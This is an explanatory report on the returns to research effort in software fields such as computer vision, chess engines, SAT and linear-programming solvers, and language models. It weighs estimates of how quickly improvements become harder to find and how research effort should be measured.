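Effort and productivity rose so closely together, with a correlation of 0.974, that the test could easily miss a real influence, so the result doesn't show that research is useless. If effort does matter, r is fairly secure, since the fits with a positive lambda put it at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06. But the belief that effort matters has to come from somewhere else. Without it, the US figures are no evidence that improvements are getting harder to find, and Erdil and colleagues think much the same applies to the study's other cases.

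### New supplies of easy improvements

A field can also find a new set of easy improvements. The neural network behind Stockfish's jump in efficiency in 2020, for example, made new kinds of improvement possible, such as better training data and network designs, which work on the old method would not have produced.

A single breakthrough raises the growth rate only temporarily. In the computer vision example, growth falls to 0.17 a year after five years of constant effort. If a new method then suddenly doubled the pace to 0.33, growth would still fall to 0.13 five years later, compared with 0.09 without the breakthrough. In the long run, the software remains about twice as efficient as it would otherwise have been, but researchers need a succession of breakthroughs to keep the growth rate up.

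Estimates of beta therefore depend on how broadly an analyst defines a field. An analyst who studied only vacuum tubes would have seen progress slow, and would have missed the transistors that took over in computing hardware as a whole. Nicholas Bloom has said that it seems obvious that individual areas slow down, and that the question is whether enough new ones appear to make up for it.

Breakthroughs are also hard to include in a forecast. The model that Erdil and colleagues fitted to the chess data allows for sudden jumps, but their simulations rarely produced one as large as the jump in 2020. If more research brings breakthroughs sooner, r already includes part of their effect. If breakthroughs come from outside the field, they raise theta and can make the estimate of r too high. Larger computers can similarly open up easy improvements by making new methods worth trying.

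Forethought expects a physical limit to what software can do on a fixed amount of hardware. At that limit, r would be zero because no amount of research could improve the software further. Nobody knows how far away the limit is.

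## How differently has research effort grown across software fields?

The number of people publishing on computer vision with modern neural networks doubled about every 13 months between 2012 and 2022, while the number publishing on linear programming doubled about every nine and a half years between 1998 and 2018. Both figures follow from the software case studies of Erdil and colleagues, which are still the broadest comparison of research effort with software progress. The case studies have very little data on four fields and a great deal on a fifth, computer chess.

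A 2025 comparison by Ho and Whitfill covers only branches of AI. It makes new estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning and adds language models, but leaves out chess and the solvers. Chan and colleagues list its 90% ranges for r as 0.73 to 2.09 for vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning. Both are slightly lower than the 2024 ranges below.

### Counting authors

The OpenAlex database labels papers with subject tags. For each field, Erdil and colleagues chose the tags that seemed to fit best and counted how many different people had published papers under them. They used a single tag for three of the fields ("reinforcement learning", "boolean satisfiability problem" and "linear programming"). For computer vision, they required papers to have both the "computer vision" and "deep learning" tags (deep learning is the use of neural networks with many layers).

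The second tag probably makes the count grow faster. Someone who had studied computer vision for twenty years would enter the count only with a first paper on deep learning, so part of the growth comes from experienced researchers changing their methods. They could arguably be counted as new effort, since they had not worked on neural networks before. But counting everyone in computer vision would probably show slower growth and therefore give a higher r.

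The count also treats all authors alike. A student with one paper adds as much as a professor with ten, and someone who uses a linear programming solver to plan bus routes may add as much as someone who makes the solver faster. This does not distort the measured growth if the mix of authors stayed the same over time, but nobody has checked whether it did. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to the choice of tags. They had only one measurement of progress per field, so they could not test which tags explained progress best.

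### Estimating r from a single growth rate

For these fields, Erdil and colleagues used a version of the Jones law with a fourth unknown, for random fluctuations. One average growth rate can't determine four unknowns, so they used Bayesian inference, which starts from a wide range of possible values and gives more weight to those that would make the observed data likely.

They began by assuming that lambda and beta each had an even chance of being above or below 1, and a 90% chance of lying between 0.08 and 12.7. Since r is lambda divided by beta, its median was 1 and its 90% range ran from 0.027 to 37.5. They also assumed that each field was improving at a pace close to balanced growth when the record began, because effort and efficiency grow exponentially together in many fields. A computer then sampled combinations of the four unknowns, favouring those that made a field's total gain in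 efficiency likely, given its author counts.

| | r, 5th percentile | r, median | r, 95th percentile | Growth-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any data | 0.027 | 1.0 | 37.5 | |
| Computer vision | 0.82 | 1.44 | 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 | 1.58 | 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 1.28 | 3.54 | 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 0.25 | 1.08 | 3.10 | 1.51 |

Before any data were used, the top of the range was 1,400 times the bottom. A single growth rate reduced that ratio to about 3 for computer vision, 5 for SAT solvers, 8 for reinforcement learning and 13 for linear programming.

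The ranges for r are narrower in fields where efficiency doubled more times. Over the period, it doubled about 13 times in computer vision, 10 times in SAT solvers, 4 times in reinforcement learning and 3 times in linear programming. The number of doublings matters because a field that starts well above or below balanced growth gets closer to it as improvements accumulate. After 13 doublings, the starting pace hardly matters and we can infer a lot about r from the average growth rate, whereas after three it is still hard to distinguish a fast start from a high r.

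Every median lies between 1, where the calculation started, and the growth-rate ratio. For computer vision, it has moved almost all the way to the ratio. For linear programming, it has barely moved, so the estimate of 1.1 reflects the starting assumption more than the data. Erdil and colleagues caution that the assumed starting pace also has a large influence on the results. If a field improves much more slowly than that pace, the calculation tends to attribute part of the difference to a low r.

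The separate estimates of lambda and beta are even more uncertain. The median lambda for SAT solvers is 2.1, with a 90% range of 0.39 to 11.3. Taken literally, a lambda of 2.1 means that twice as many researchers would make progress more than four times as fast, which is hard to believe of any field. The estimate is high because the author count grew slowly while the assumed progress was fast.

In its summary, Epoch AI treats none of the four results as significantly above 1. Judged by its range alone, the SAT solver result is an exception, since even the 5th percentile is 1.28. But Erdil and colleagues assumed the efficiency figure behind that range, basing it on the pace of hardware improvement, so the range looks more precise than it is.

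Despite these weaknesses, Erdil and colleagues prefer the Bayesian estimates to the simple growth-rate ratio. Both methods depend on the Jones law being right, and one data point isn't enough to test that. The Bayesian method at least gives a range and allows that a field may not have been in balanced growth.

### Progress compared with effort

For each field, the paper gives the ratio of efficiency growth to growth in the number of authors, but not the growth in authors. In computer vision, for example, efficiency grew at 0.92 a year and the ratio is 1.45, so the number of authors must have grown at 0.92 / 1.45, or 0.64 a year. The table includes the chess engine Stockfish, for which Erdil and colleagues report the growth of effort directly. The last column shows how fast each field would have improved in balanced growth if r were 1.5 everywhere.

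| Field | Period | Efficiency growth per year | Effort growth per year | Doubling time of effort (calculated) | Efficiency growth if r were 1.5 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 0.92 | 0.64 (calculated) | 13 months | 0.96 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 0.76 | 0.46 (calculated) | 18 months | 0.68 |
| Stockfish | 2013–2024 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 3 years | 0.35 |
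| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 0.35 | 0.08 (calculated) | 8 years | 0.12 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 0.11 | 0.07 (calculated) | 9.5 years | 0.11 |

The five fields rank in the same order in both growth columns, as one would expect if investment drives measured progress. A random ordering would match only one time in 120. The clearest case is computer vision, where software improved more than eight times as fast as in linear programming and research effort grew almost nine times as fast. On these figures, improvements were no easier to find in computer vision than in linear programming, one of the slowest-moving fields in computing, and the difference in effort growth could explain the whole gap in progress.

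The other comparisons fit less well. The author counts for SAT solvers and linear programming grew at almost the same rate, yet SAT solvers improved three times as fast. Based on author counts, SAT solvers should have improved about an eighth as fast as computer vision, but they improved more than a third as fast. Either research on SAT solvers was unusually productive, or at least one of the numbers is wrong. The efficiency figure is the most likely to be wrong, since nobody measured it directly. If r were 1.5, the efficiency of SAT solvers would have doubled every five or six years instead of every two.

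All four author-count fields could still share a single r, because any value between 1.28 and 2.42 lies inside all four 90% ranges. Stockfish fits less well, because its detailed estimate of 0.83 is below that range.

The matching order is weaker evidence than odds of one in 120 suggest, because the table in effect compares one fast-growing group of fields with one slow-growing group, with chess in between. Computer vision and reinforcement learning both grew with the same boom in neural networks, while SAT solvers and linear programming are both older fields with settled research communities. Any other difference between the two groups could explain the pattern, including the much faster growth of computing power in AI. The order also can't show which way causation runs, since fast progress attracts researchers.

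The figures for reinforcement learning also cover four years in the middle of a boom, while those for linear programming cover two decades. Growth during a four-year boom would look much slower if it were averaged over twenty years.

The rows also measure different kinds of efficiency. Epoch AI notes that only running time, the measure for chess and the two kinds of solver, matches the simplest models of AI systems doing research, in which more efficient software directly allows the same hardware to run more AI researchers. Tadepalli therefore relies mainly on the computation needed to run language models, not to train them. Nobody knows whether r is similar for the different kinds of efficiency.

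Finally, four rows of the effort column count authors, while the Stockfish row counts tests run on donated computers. If computing power for experiments in the other fields grew faster than the number of researchers, as it certainly did in AI, the effort figures for those fields are too low compared with the one for chess.

### The Stockfish record

Epoch AI gives most weight to Stockfish because it has by far the best data. The developers measure the engine's strength each time they make important changes, and the testing platform, Fishtest, records how much work went into finding them.

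The conversion that counts about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency follows a simple formula:

efficiency gain = exp(Elo gain / 143)

Stockfish gained about 79 points a year, which corresponds to an average growth rate of 0.55 a year. After ten years, it needed roughly 1/240 of the original running time to play equally well. The formula uses the same constant throughout, so if extra running time adds fewer points for a very strong engine than for a weaker one, the formula understates recent gains and exaggerates the slowdown.

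Erdil and colleagues measured research effort on the chess engine Stockfish by the number of tests completed per day, averaged over 30 days. In each test, volunteers' computers play a changed version against the existing one many times, and the developers keep the change if the changed version wins often enough. The developers tested nearly 13,000 changes for Stockfish 15 and kept the best 200. Over the preceding year, the volunteers' computers had played roughly a billion games.

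Most of these games are needed because the remaining improvements are small. To detect a gain half as large with the same confidence, a test needs about four times as many games. The number of tests doesn't reflect this, since a long test counts the same as a short one. If tests have become longer over the years, the computing power used for them grew faster than 0.23 a year, which by itself would make the growth-rate ratio too high.

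The count also excludes the developers' own time. To combine different inputs, Cunningham and colleagues recommend weighting the growth of each by its share of spending. That works for a company with a payroll and a hardware budget, but Stockfish depends on volunteers and donated computers, so it has no natural set of weights.

### The jump in 2020

Stockfish originally judged positions with rules that its developers had written and tuned. In September 2020, version 12 became the first official release to use a small neural network instead. Stockfish's developers reported that it would typically win at least ten times as many pairs of games against version 11 as it lost. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of draws in human chess, puts the gain at roughly 130 Elo points. By the formula above, that made the engine 2.5 times as efficient, equal to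 about 20 months of progress at the average rate. Other releases bring much smaller gains. Stockfish's developers report that version 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17, which would make it 1.4 times as efficient.

Much of the research behind the jump took place outside Fishtest. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess with a neural network, had already beaten Stockfish in late 2017, winning 28 of 100 games and drawing the rest. The type of network that Stockfish adopted came from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and its main advantage was that it ran quickly on ordinary processors. The Fishtest record includes the tuning of this network for chess but not its invention.

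So the efficiency figures include a gain that the effort figures only partly cover. This inflates the growth-rate ratio slightly. Removing all 130 points from a ten-year record lowers average efficiency growth from 0.55 to 0.46 and the ratio from 2.4 to 2.0.

### Why the growth-rate ratio is three times too high

With 255 measurements, Erdil and colleagues could fit the Jones law to the actual course of progress. In their model, research effort sets the speed of a clock. Doubling the effort makes the clock run 2^lambda times as fast, and each tick brings some progress plus random variation. They allowed this variation to include occasional large jumps, because a model with only small fluctuations would have counted the gain from the neural network as ordinary progress and distorted the exponents.

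The fitted r of 0.83 has a standard error of 0.15, so the growth-rate ratio of 2.4 is about ten standard errors above it, too far for random noise to explain. The way the paper expresses growth doesn't explain the gap either. If its 55% and 23% are yearly percentages rather than continuous rates, the ratio is still 2.1.

The main reason is that Stockfish was nowhere near balanced growth when the record began. Its growth averaged 0.55 a year, far above the sustainable rate of 0.19, because there were many easy improvements to make in the early years.

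A simple calculation shows how long those early gains distort the ratio. Take the fitted lambda of 0.39 and beta of 0.48, let effort grow at 0.23 a year and leave out luck. To average 0.55 a year over ten years, efficiency has to start out growing at about 1.64 a year, which means doubling every five months. The rest follows from the Jones law:

| Years since the start | Growth rate of efficiency at that point | Growth-rate ratio for the whole record so far |
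|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 0.19 | 1.3 |

After 40 years the growth rate is nearly constant, but the ratio is still more than 50% above the true r of 0.82.

Dropping the first five of the ten years would lower the ratio from 2.4 to 1.5, which is still nearly twice the true value.

Erdil and colleagues describe a better shortcut for anyone who already knows lambda. Under the Jones law, past effort accumulates, and each year contributes effort raised to the power lambda. The analyst adds up these contributions from the start of the record to two later dates and compares the totals with efficiency on the same dates:

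beta ≈ log(later total / earlier total) / log(later efficiency / earlier efficiency)

On the path in the table, the total grows 2.6-fold between year 5 and year 10 while efficiency grows 5.8-fold. This gives a beta of 0.54 and an r of 0.73, reasonably close to the true value of r, 0.82.

Applying the shortcut to the same path with a lambda of 1 gives an r of about 1.2. The finding that r is below 1 in chess therefore depends on the finding that extra testing speeds up progress only a little. If testers worked hardest when improvements were scarce, the estimate of lambda is too low and r could well be above 1. Even at face value, the estimate of r is only slightly more than one standard error below 1, and Erdil and colleagues do not claim that it is significantly lower.

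The standard error of 0.15 also leaves out uncertainty about the choice of model, because it measures only how much the estimate would vary under the model Erdil and colleagues chose. There are several reasonable ways to add randomness to the Jones law, and they found that the choice makes a substantial difference to lambda, beta and r.

### Whether testing drives progress

Although lambda is low, the Stockfish data fit the Jones law significantly better if testing has some influence on progress than if it has none (p = 0.004). If testing had no influence, an improvement in fit at least this large would occur by chance about four times in a thousand.

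As a second check, they fitted both models to the first 80% of the measurements and used them to predict the rest. The model with an influence gave the later data a probability about 16 times as high as the other model did, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. The first 80% had to include the neural network. Without it, both models treated large jumps as unlikely, and the winner was whichever happened to give the 2020 jump a higher probability.

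Chess gives a clearer result than the US economy because the number of Stockfish tests rose and fell without matching changes in efficiency. In the US economy, effort and productivity rose almost together.

The influence is modest at the fitted lambda, and the p-value of 0.004 doesn't measure its size. The p-value also doesn't show that r is below 1 or that tests are the best measure of effort. Another measure, such as the number of active developers or the total computing time, might fit better. Reverse causation is also possible, and Erdil and colleagues accept that a different model or additional controls might overturn the result.

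Even so, chess is the only one of the five fields where the chosen measure of effort has passed such a test. Erdil and colleagues consider passing it a minimum requirement for using a measure in forecasts. Author counts can't be tested this way because there is only one growth rate per field.

### How far off the other ratios could be

The ratio was misleading in chess because the field adjusts slowly, and the same could be true of other fields. The next table shows roughly how long each field takes to close half the gap, using the earlier formula, 0.69 / (lambda × growth of effort). It gives one time using the field's own median lambda and another using the chess value of 0.39, the only lambda based on detailed software data.

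| Field | Years of data | Time to close half the gap, own lambda | Time to close half the gap, lambda of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 10 | 9 months | 2.8 years |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1.0 years | 3.9 years |
| SAT solvers | 21 | 3.9 years | 21 years |
| Linear programming | 20 | 7.6 years | 24 years |

Computer vision has the most reliable ratio, at 1.45. Even with the low lambda, the gap halves more than three times over the field's ten-year record, so the ratio is unlikely to be as far off as the one for chess. Ratios are more reliable when effort grows fast, provided that the growth was steady and the analyst counted the effort correctly.

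The reinforcement learning record is too short to give the same assurance. If lambda is as low as in chess, the record covers about one halving, and the ratio of 1.66 could partly reflect how fast the field was already progressing in 2015.

The ratios for the two kinds of solver may be wrong because research effort on them grew slowly. With a lambda of 0.39, SAT solvers would have closed only half of any gap that existed in 1997 by 2018, and linear programming less than half of any gap that existed in 1998. The ratio is too high, as in chess, if a burst of new methods had just arrived when the record began, and too low if the field was progressing slowly then. The ratios for computer vision and linear programming, 1.45 and 1.51, may therefore be close partly by coincidence, since the linear programming ratio depends heavily on the state of the field in 1998.

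## What if effort on older algorithms grew faster than assumed?

An author count at least covers people who published on the problem in question. For algorithms in general, Forethought had to use a much cruder measure of effort, the US computing workforce. Between 1970 and 2014, programming jobs grew about 12-fold, bachelor's degrees in computer science about 25-fold and master's degrees about 20-fold, each roughly 7% a year. Forethought compared this with a finding that the median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4, which is above the median estimate for any field in the previous section.

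The number of people working on algorithms may have grown much faster than the number of programmers. If effort grew twice as fast as assumed, the correction formula given earlier halves r.

| Effort growth per year | Growth in effort, 1970–2014 | r |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | × 20 | 4 |
| 14% | × 320 | 2 |
| 28% | × 52,000 | 1 |

With continuous rates, the last column would read 3.6, 1.9 and 1.0.

The middle column shows how far the objection can go. If 100 people worked on algorithms in 1970, growth of 14% a year would mean about 32,000 by 2014, which is believable. Growth of 28% would mean more than five million. Faster effort growth could easily halve the estimate of r but is very unlikely to bring it down to 1 by itself. Forethought calls its assumptions questionable, advises taking the result with an "especially large grain of salt", and gives more weight to data on language models.

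### Where the 28% comes from

The efficiency figure comes from Sherry and Thompson (2021). *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* examined whether the famous gains in linear solvers were typical. In 2010, a council of scientists advising the US president had written that in many areas, better algorithms had brought far larger gains than faster processors, but its evidence came only from linear solvers.

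Sherry and Thompson went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and grouped the algorithms into 113 families, each made up of algorithms that solve the same problem, such as putting a list in order. They then compared how many steps successive algorithms need in the worst case, as a function of the problem's size, n. If an old method needs about n² steps and a new one about n log n, the gain is the first number divided by the second. They checked this shortcut, which ignores constant factors, against fuller step counts for 65% of the families and found almost no difference.

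The gain depends heavily on the problem size, n. Going from n² to n log n saves a factor of about 100 on a list of a thousand items and a factor of 33 million on a list of a billion. The median family therefore improved by 6% a year for problems of size one thousand, 15% for one million and 28% for one billion. Forethought used the 28% figure because AI systems work with very large datasets. If effort growth stays at 7%, the 6% and 15% figures give an r of about 0.9 and 2.1. The choice of problem size can therefore push r below 1, which faster effort growth can't plausibly do. If the right size is a million and effort grew at 14%, r is about 1.1.

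The median is also sensitive to which families are in the sample. Just under half of them improved little or not at all, even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. The median family is only just among those that improved, so a few more families with little or no improvement would have brought the median, and r with it, close to zero.

The method also misses some progress. Sherry and Thompson left out approximate methods, savings in memory and better use of parallel processors. They also counted a move from one exponential-time algorithm to another as no gain, because both are too slow for large problems. By that rule, SAT would show no progress, since every solver then known could still need exponential time in the worst case. Yet SAT solvers improved a great deal on the problems people used them to solve.

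### Families that improved and then stopped

The maximum subarray problem, one family in the study, shows how misleading an average rate can be. The problem is to find the stretch of consecutive numbers with the largest sum in a list of n numbers. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a method that took about n³ steps. Within two years Grenander had cut this to n², and Michael Shamos to n log n. Joseph Kadane reduced it to n in 1982, and the improvements ended there.

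For a list of a million numbers, the three steps reduced the work by factors of one million, 50,000 and 20. Averaged over 1977 to 2019, that is a growth rate of 0.66 a year, equivalent to efficiency doubling nearly every year. But there was no progress in the last 37 of those years, and none was possible, because any method has to read each number at least once.

This is an extreme case of easy gains running out, but it doesn't follow the Jones law, in which progress slows but never stops. Fitting the law to this family would give a beta that depended mostly on the year the data ended. Most families provide even less data, since the average one had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

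Progress across the whole sample slowed as well. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the families already known, and in later decades the share fell. Sherry and Thompson suggest that researchers may have "fished out" the easy ideas, that some algorithms were already the best possible, or that people had moved on to approximate methods. Only the first explanation is the low-hanging-fruit effect. If people had moved on to approximate methods, effort on these problems fell, so the workforce figures overstate its growth and r was higher than 4. The study has no data on effort, so it can't separate the explanations.

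### Early evidence from six domains

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2013) had already looked for patterns in how software improves.

| Domain | Progress | Software's share of it |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | Solving times in competitions fell by around 10% a year | Nearly all |
| Chess and Go | About 50 Elo points a year in chess, one handicap stone a year in Go | About half |
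| Factoring large numbers | The record grew by 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |
| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Mixed-integer programming | Speed doubled roughly every year | All (fixed hardware) |
| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

Mixed-integer programming is linear programming in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send. Grace warns that people had drawn attention to this field, and to the physics simulations, because they had improved quickly. Competitions give a fairer picture than examples chosen after their progress was known.

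The report has too little data on effort to estimate r. Grace points out that even when a chess program has a single author, nobody knows how many hours that person spent on it or how many of the ideas came from other people. One of the few figures on investment is for biometrics, where the US Department of Defense increased its yearly funding from $377 million in 2007 to $770 million in 2011. That is growth of 0.18 a year, but the money paid for much more than research on face recognition.

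Grace found signs that the largest gains come early. In records collected by the SAT researcher João Marques-Silva, one problem took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994, 0.11 seconds in 1996 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. Solving it became about 16,000 times faster in the first two years and 11 times faster in the next five. However, Marques-Silva chose the problems to illustrate fast progress, and the hardware is unknown.

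The competition data are better. Grace followed 189 problems that appeared in two consecutive contests between 2007 and 2011. Solving times fell by 24% a year for problems that had taken more than 100 seconds, but by only 9% for those that had taken less than one second. Gains on each problem shrink once it becomes easy. Yet progress on the whole set sped up, from 13% a year in the first two years to 36% in the next two. The field can keep progressing even when solvers have little left to gain on old problems, as long as there are harder ones to work on.

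The computer scientist Ernest Davis told one of Grace's collaborators how progress in machine learning typically goes. First, a trivial method does fairly well. For example, assuming that a pronoun refers to the most recent candidate is right 75% to 80% of the time. Some easy improvements then make a notable difference, large amounts of data and tuning add a little more, and "then things get really tough". Davis's example was software that extracts facts from news stories. Its accuracy rose from about 40% in 1979 to around 65% some 35 years later, though the tests were not strictly comparable.

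Davis mentioned an important exception. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team entered a neural network in an image-recognition contest and made errors on about 15% of the images, compared with about 25% for everyone else. The growth rate of 0.92 a year for computer vision comes from a record that begins that year, just as many new easy improvements became possible. Some of that growth may therefore reflect an opportunity that the field can't recreate at will.

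### SAT solvers and the two-year doubling time

In the previous section, SAT solvers seemed to improve three times as fast as linear programming, even though the number of authors grew at about the same rate in both fields. The efficiency figure for SAT solvers goes back to *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020). They ran solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a computer from 1999, and solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a computer from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds per problem on a set of 200 problems.

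| | Problems solved on the 1999 computer | Problems solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three old solvers | 37, 48, 73 | 93, 71, 76 |
| Three new solvers | 106, 98, 77 | 188, 190, 195 |

New software on the old machine solved 94 problems on average, and old software on the new machine solved 80. When the best solver was chosen for each problem, both combinations solved 124. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

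Erdil and colleagues took a two-year doubling time from Moore's law, which implies that hardware gave SAT solvers a 1,000-fold gain in 20 years. But a program that runs on one processor core gains much less. Koch, Berthold and colleagues ran the same old optimisation code on two machines a similar number of years apart and found the newer one only about 20 times as fast (*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, 2022).

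If SAT solving gained about as much from hardware, a draw between the teams would mean that the software became about 20 times as efficient, growing by 0.15 a year and doubling every 4.6 years instead of every two. The growth-rate ratio for SAT solvers would then fall from 4.2 to about 1.8, close to the values for computer vision and linear programming, which would resolve most of the puzzle. Grace's competition data also suggest slower growth. Solving times for the 189 repeated problems fell by an average of 19% a year, which is equivalent to efficiency growth of 0.21 a year.

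Even this is rough, because the number of problems solved in 15 minutes isn't a direct measure of speed. The oldest solver, Grasp, solved only three more problems on the new computer than on the old. The newest, MapleSat19, performed best on modern hardware but worst of its team on the old machine, perhaps because its developers had tuned it for modern processors.

The measured growth also depends on the starting date. In the late 1990s, SAT solvers began to learn from dead ends and avoid repeating them, and all three old solvers in the contest already did this. Fichte and colleagues also ran solvers that Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style to represent different periods. On the 2019 computer, Knuth's version of the earlier approach solved 4 problems, or 45 with preprocessing, while his version that learns solved 98, or 104 with preprocessing. A record that started a few years earlier would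 have included this jump and shown much faster growth.

### Linear programming after the early gains

Koch and colleagues compared the fastest available solver for each problem around 2001 with the fastest in 2020. Algorithms had become about nine times as fast for linear programming and about 50 times as fast for mixed-integer programming. Earlier studies they cite suggest that algorithms in both fields had once improved faster.

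| Field | Period | Gain from algorithms | Growth rate per year (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 1987–2001 | × 1,000 | 0.49 |
| Linear programming | 1997–2001 | × 2.3 | 0.21 |
| Linear programming | 2001–2020 | × 9 | 0.11 |
| Mixed-integer programming | 1997–2002 | × 12 | 0.50 |
| Mixed-integer programming | 2002–2012 | × 4.7 | 0.15 |
| Mixed-integer programming | 2001–2020 | × 50 | 0.20 |

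Koch and colleagues describe theoretical progress in linear programming over the two decades they studied as "quite limited". Grace mentions a lecture in which the solver developer Robert Bixby showed a 3,300-fold gain before 2004 and little improvement between 2004 and 2011. The rows are not strictly comparable because the earlier studies tested a single commercial solver, CPLEX, on different problems.

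If the slowdown is real, progress in linear programming was still slowing after a burst of easy gains when the author count began in 1998. The growth-rate ratio of 1.5 would then be too high, for the same reason as in chess. If effort grew at 0.07 a year from 1987 on, the Jones law matches the 1,000-fold and 9-fold gains with an r of about 1.2 if lambda is 1, and about 0.75 if lambda is 0.4, as in chess.

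The size of a measured gain also depends on how analysts treat problems that the old solver can't finish. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, a rate of 0.64. But when Andrea Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX, the newer one was only 68 times as fast, a rate of 0.26. The old version solved just 15% of the problems within the time limit of 30,000 seconds, so its running time on the rest, and therefore the true gain, remained unknown. Koch and colleagues likewise had to set aside 149 problems that none of the old solvers could finish in a day.

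They describe how progress on a hard problem typically unfolds. A better algorithm almost always makes the problem solvable in the first place. Better algorithms and hardware then both speed up the solution until the problem counts as easy, and after that nearly all further gains come from hardware. A benchmark full of old problems will therefore show algorithmic progress slowing even if researchers are making good progress on new ones.

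### Narrow and broad counts of effort

As with chess engines, analysts can count either the specialists in a field or the whole profession around them, and the choice can raise or lower the estimate of r.

If a new field grows from 10 specialists to 1,000 in ten years while its profession doubles from 10,000 to 20,000, the number of specialists grows at 0.46 a year and the profession at 0.07. If efficiency grows at 0.5 a year, r is 1.1 when only specialists are counted and 7 when the whole profession is. Counting the whole profession makes r too high if most of its members never worked on the problem, and counting only specialists makes r too low if they relied on ideas from outside the field. In an old field that grows more slowly than its profession, these errors are reversed.

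| Error in the count | New, fast-growing field | Old, slow-growing field |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad: includes people who never worked on the problem | Effort growth too low, r too high | Effort growth too high, r too low |
| Too narrow: leaves out people whose ideas helped | Effort growth too high, r too low | Effort growth too low, r too high |

Forethought's 7% growth rate is based on a very broad count, since most programmers never try to invent an algorithm. It could be too low or too high, because the algorithm families were new for part of the period and old for the rest. Sherry and Thompson's improvement rates go back as far as 1940, when computer science hardly existed, while the workforce figures start in 1970. If effort grew 100-fold between 1945 and 1970 and then 20-fold by 2014, it grew at 0.11 a year overall, and r is about 2.2. But few people kept working on sorting or maximum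 subarrays once good methods existed, regardless of how many students took computer science degrees. For families like these, effort may have grown by much less than 7% a year, or even shrunk.

The author count for linear programming misses some of the research effort, most obviously in industry. Companies develop the leading solvers and keep many of the details secret, so Koch and colleagues could not find out exactly which features each commercial solver had added. If industrial teams grew quickly enough to bring total effort growth to 0.14 a year, the growth-rate ratio would fall from 1.5 to 0.8.

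Industrial effort has spread since then. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists new products from Cardinal Operations in 2019, Alibaba in 2020, Huawei in 2021 and 2024, and Lenovo in 2022, some of which already rank among the best on standard benchmarks. Researchers have also begun to build linear programming solvers for graphics processors, as *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes. In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used these processors. If linear programming speeds up again, an analyst who counts only the researchers who publish on it will miss much of the work behind the gains and get an r that is too high.

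## How fast has research effort on language models grown?

Much of the work on leading language models takes place inside a few companies that publish little about their research budgets, so analysts have to estimate how fast effort has grown. Ho and Whitfill measured effort in two ways. Counting research papers gives an r of about 1.9, while adding up one company's staff and computing power gives about 0.96. Both calculations use roughly the same growth of efficiency, 1.1 a year, so nearly all of the difference comes from the measure of effort.

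### Papers or payrolls

Ho and Whitfill counted the papers that OpenAlex files under both "natural language processing" and "deep learning", much as authors were counted for computer vision, and applied the same Bayesian method as Erdil and colleagues. Their central estimate of r for language models was 1.9, with a 90% range entirely above 1. It was the highest central estimate of the three branches of AI they studied, and is the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite. Working backwards, an r of 1.9 implies that the number of papers grew at about 0.6 a year, close to the rate for computer vision authors.

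Many people who train language models never publish, so Ho and Whitfill also looked at OpenAI from November 2022, when it released ChatGPT, to 2025. Its spending on computing power grew at 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85. They gave computing power a weight of 0.67, which leaves 0.33 for staff:

growth of effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

Counting staff alone would give an r of 1.3, and counting computing power alone would give 0.85. Ho and Whitfill divide every estimate by three to allow for scarce computing power holding back AI-run research, which brings them all below 1.

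The weight of 0.67 on computing power is based on OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, or 59% of the total for computing. When Ho and Whitfill counted only research staff, included pay in stock and used a broader definition of research, computing's share rose to about 75%. The weight is the midpoint of these two shares. Choosing a different weight in this range has little effect on r, because the two inputs grew at similar rates. A weight of 0.59 gives an r of 0.99, and a weight of 0.75 gives 0.93.

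A bigger problem is that the efficiency figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, which barely overlaps with the period of the OpenAI figures. Dividing the older rate of progress by the newer rate of effort is valid only if both rates were steady throughout. If effort grew at 0.6 a year during most of the earlier period, the right ratio for that period is about 1.8, not 0.96.

### Why spending shares serve as weights

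Cunningham and colleagues set out the reasoning behind such weights. Suppose a company can spend its last million dollars on either researchers or chips. If chips would bring more progress, it should move money from researchers to chips, and keep doing so until the last million brings the same progress either way. At that point, an input that takes 60% of the budget also accounts for 60% of the response to a rise in all inputs. Raising that input by 1% costs 0.6% of the budget, and it brings as much progress as spending the same money on anything else. So:

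growth of effort = sum over all inputs of (share of spending × growth of the input)

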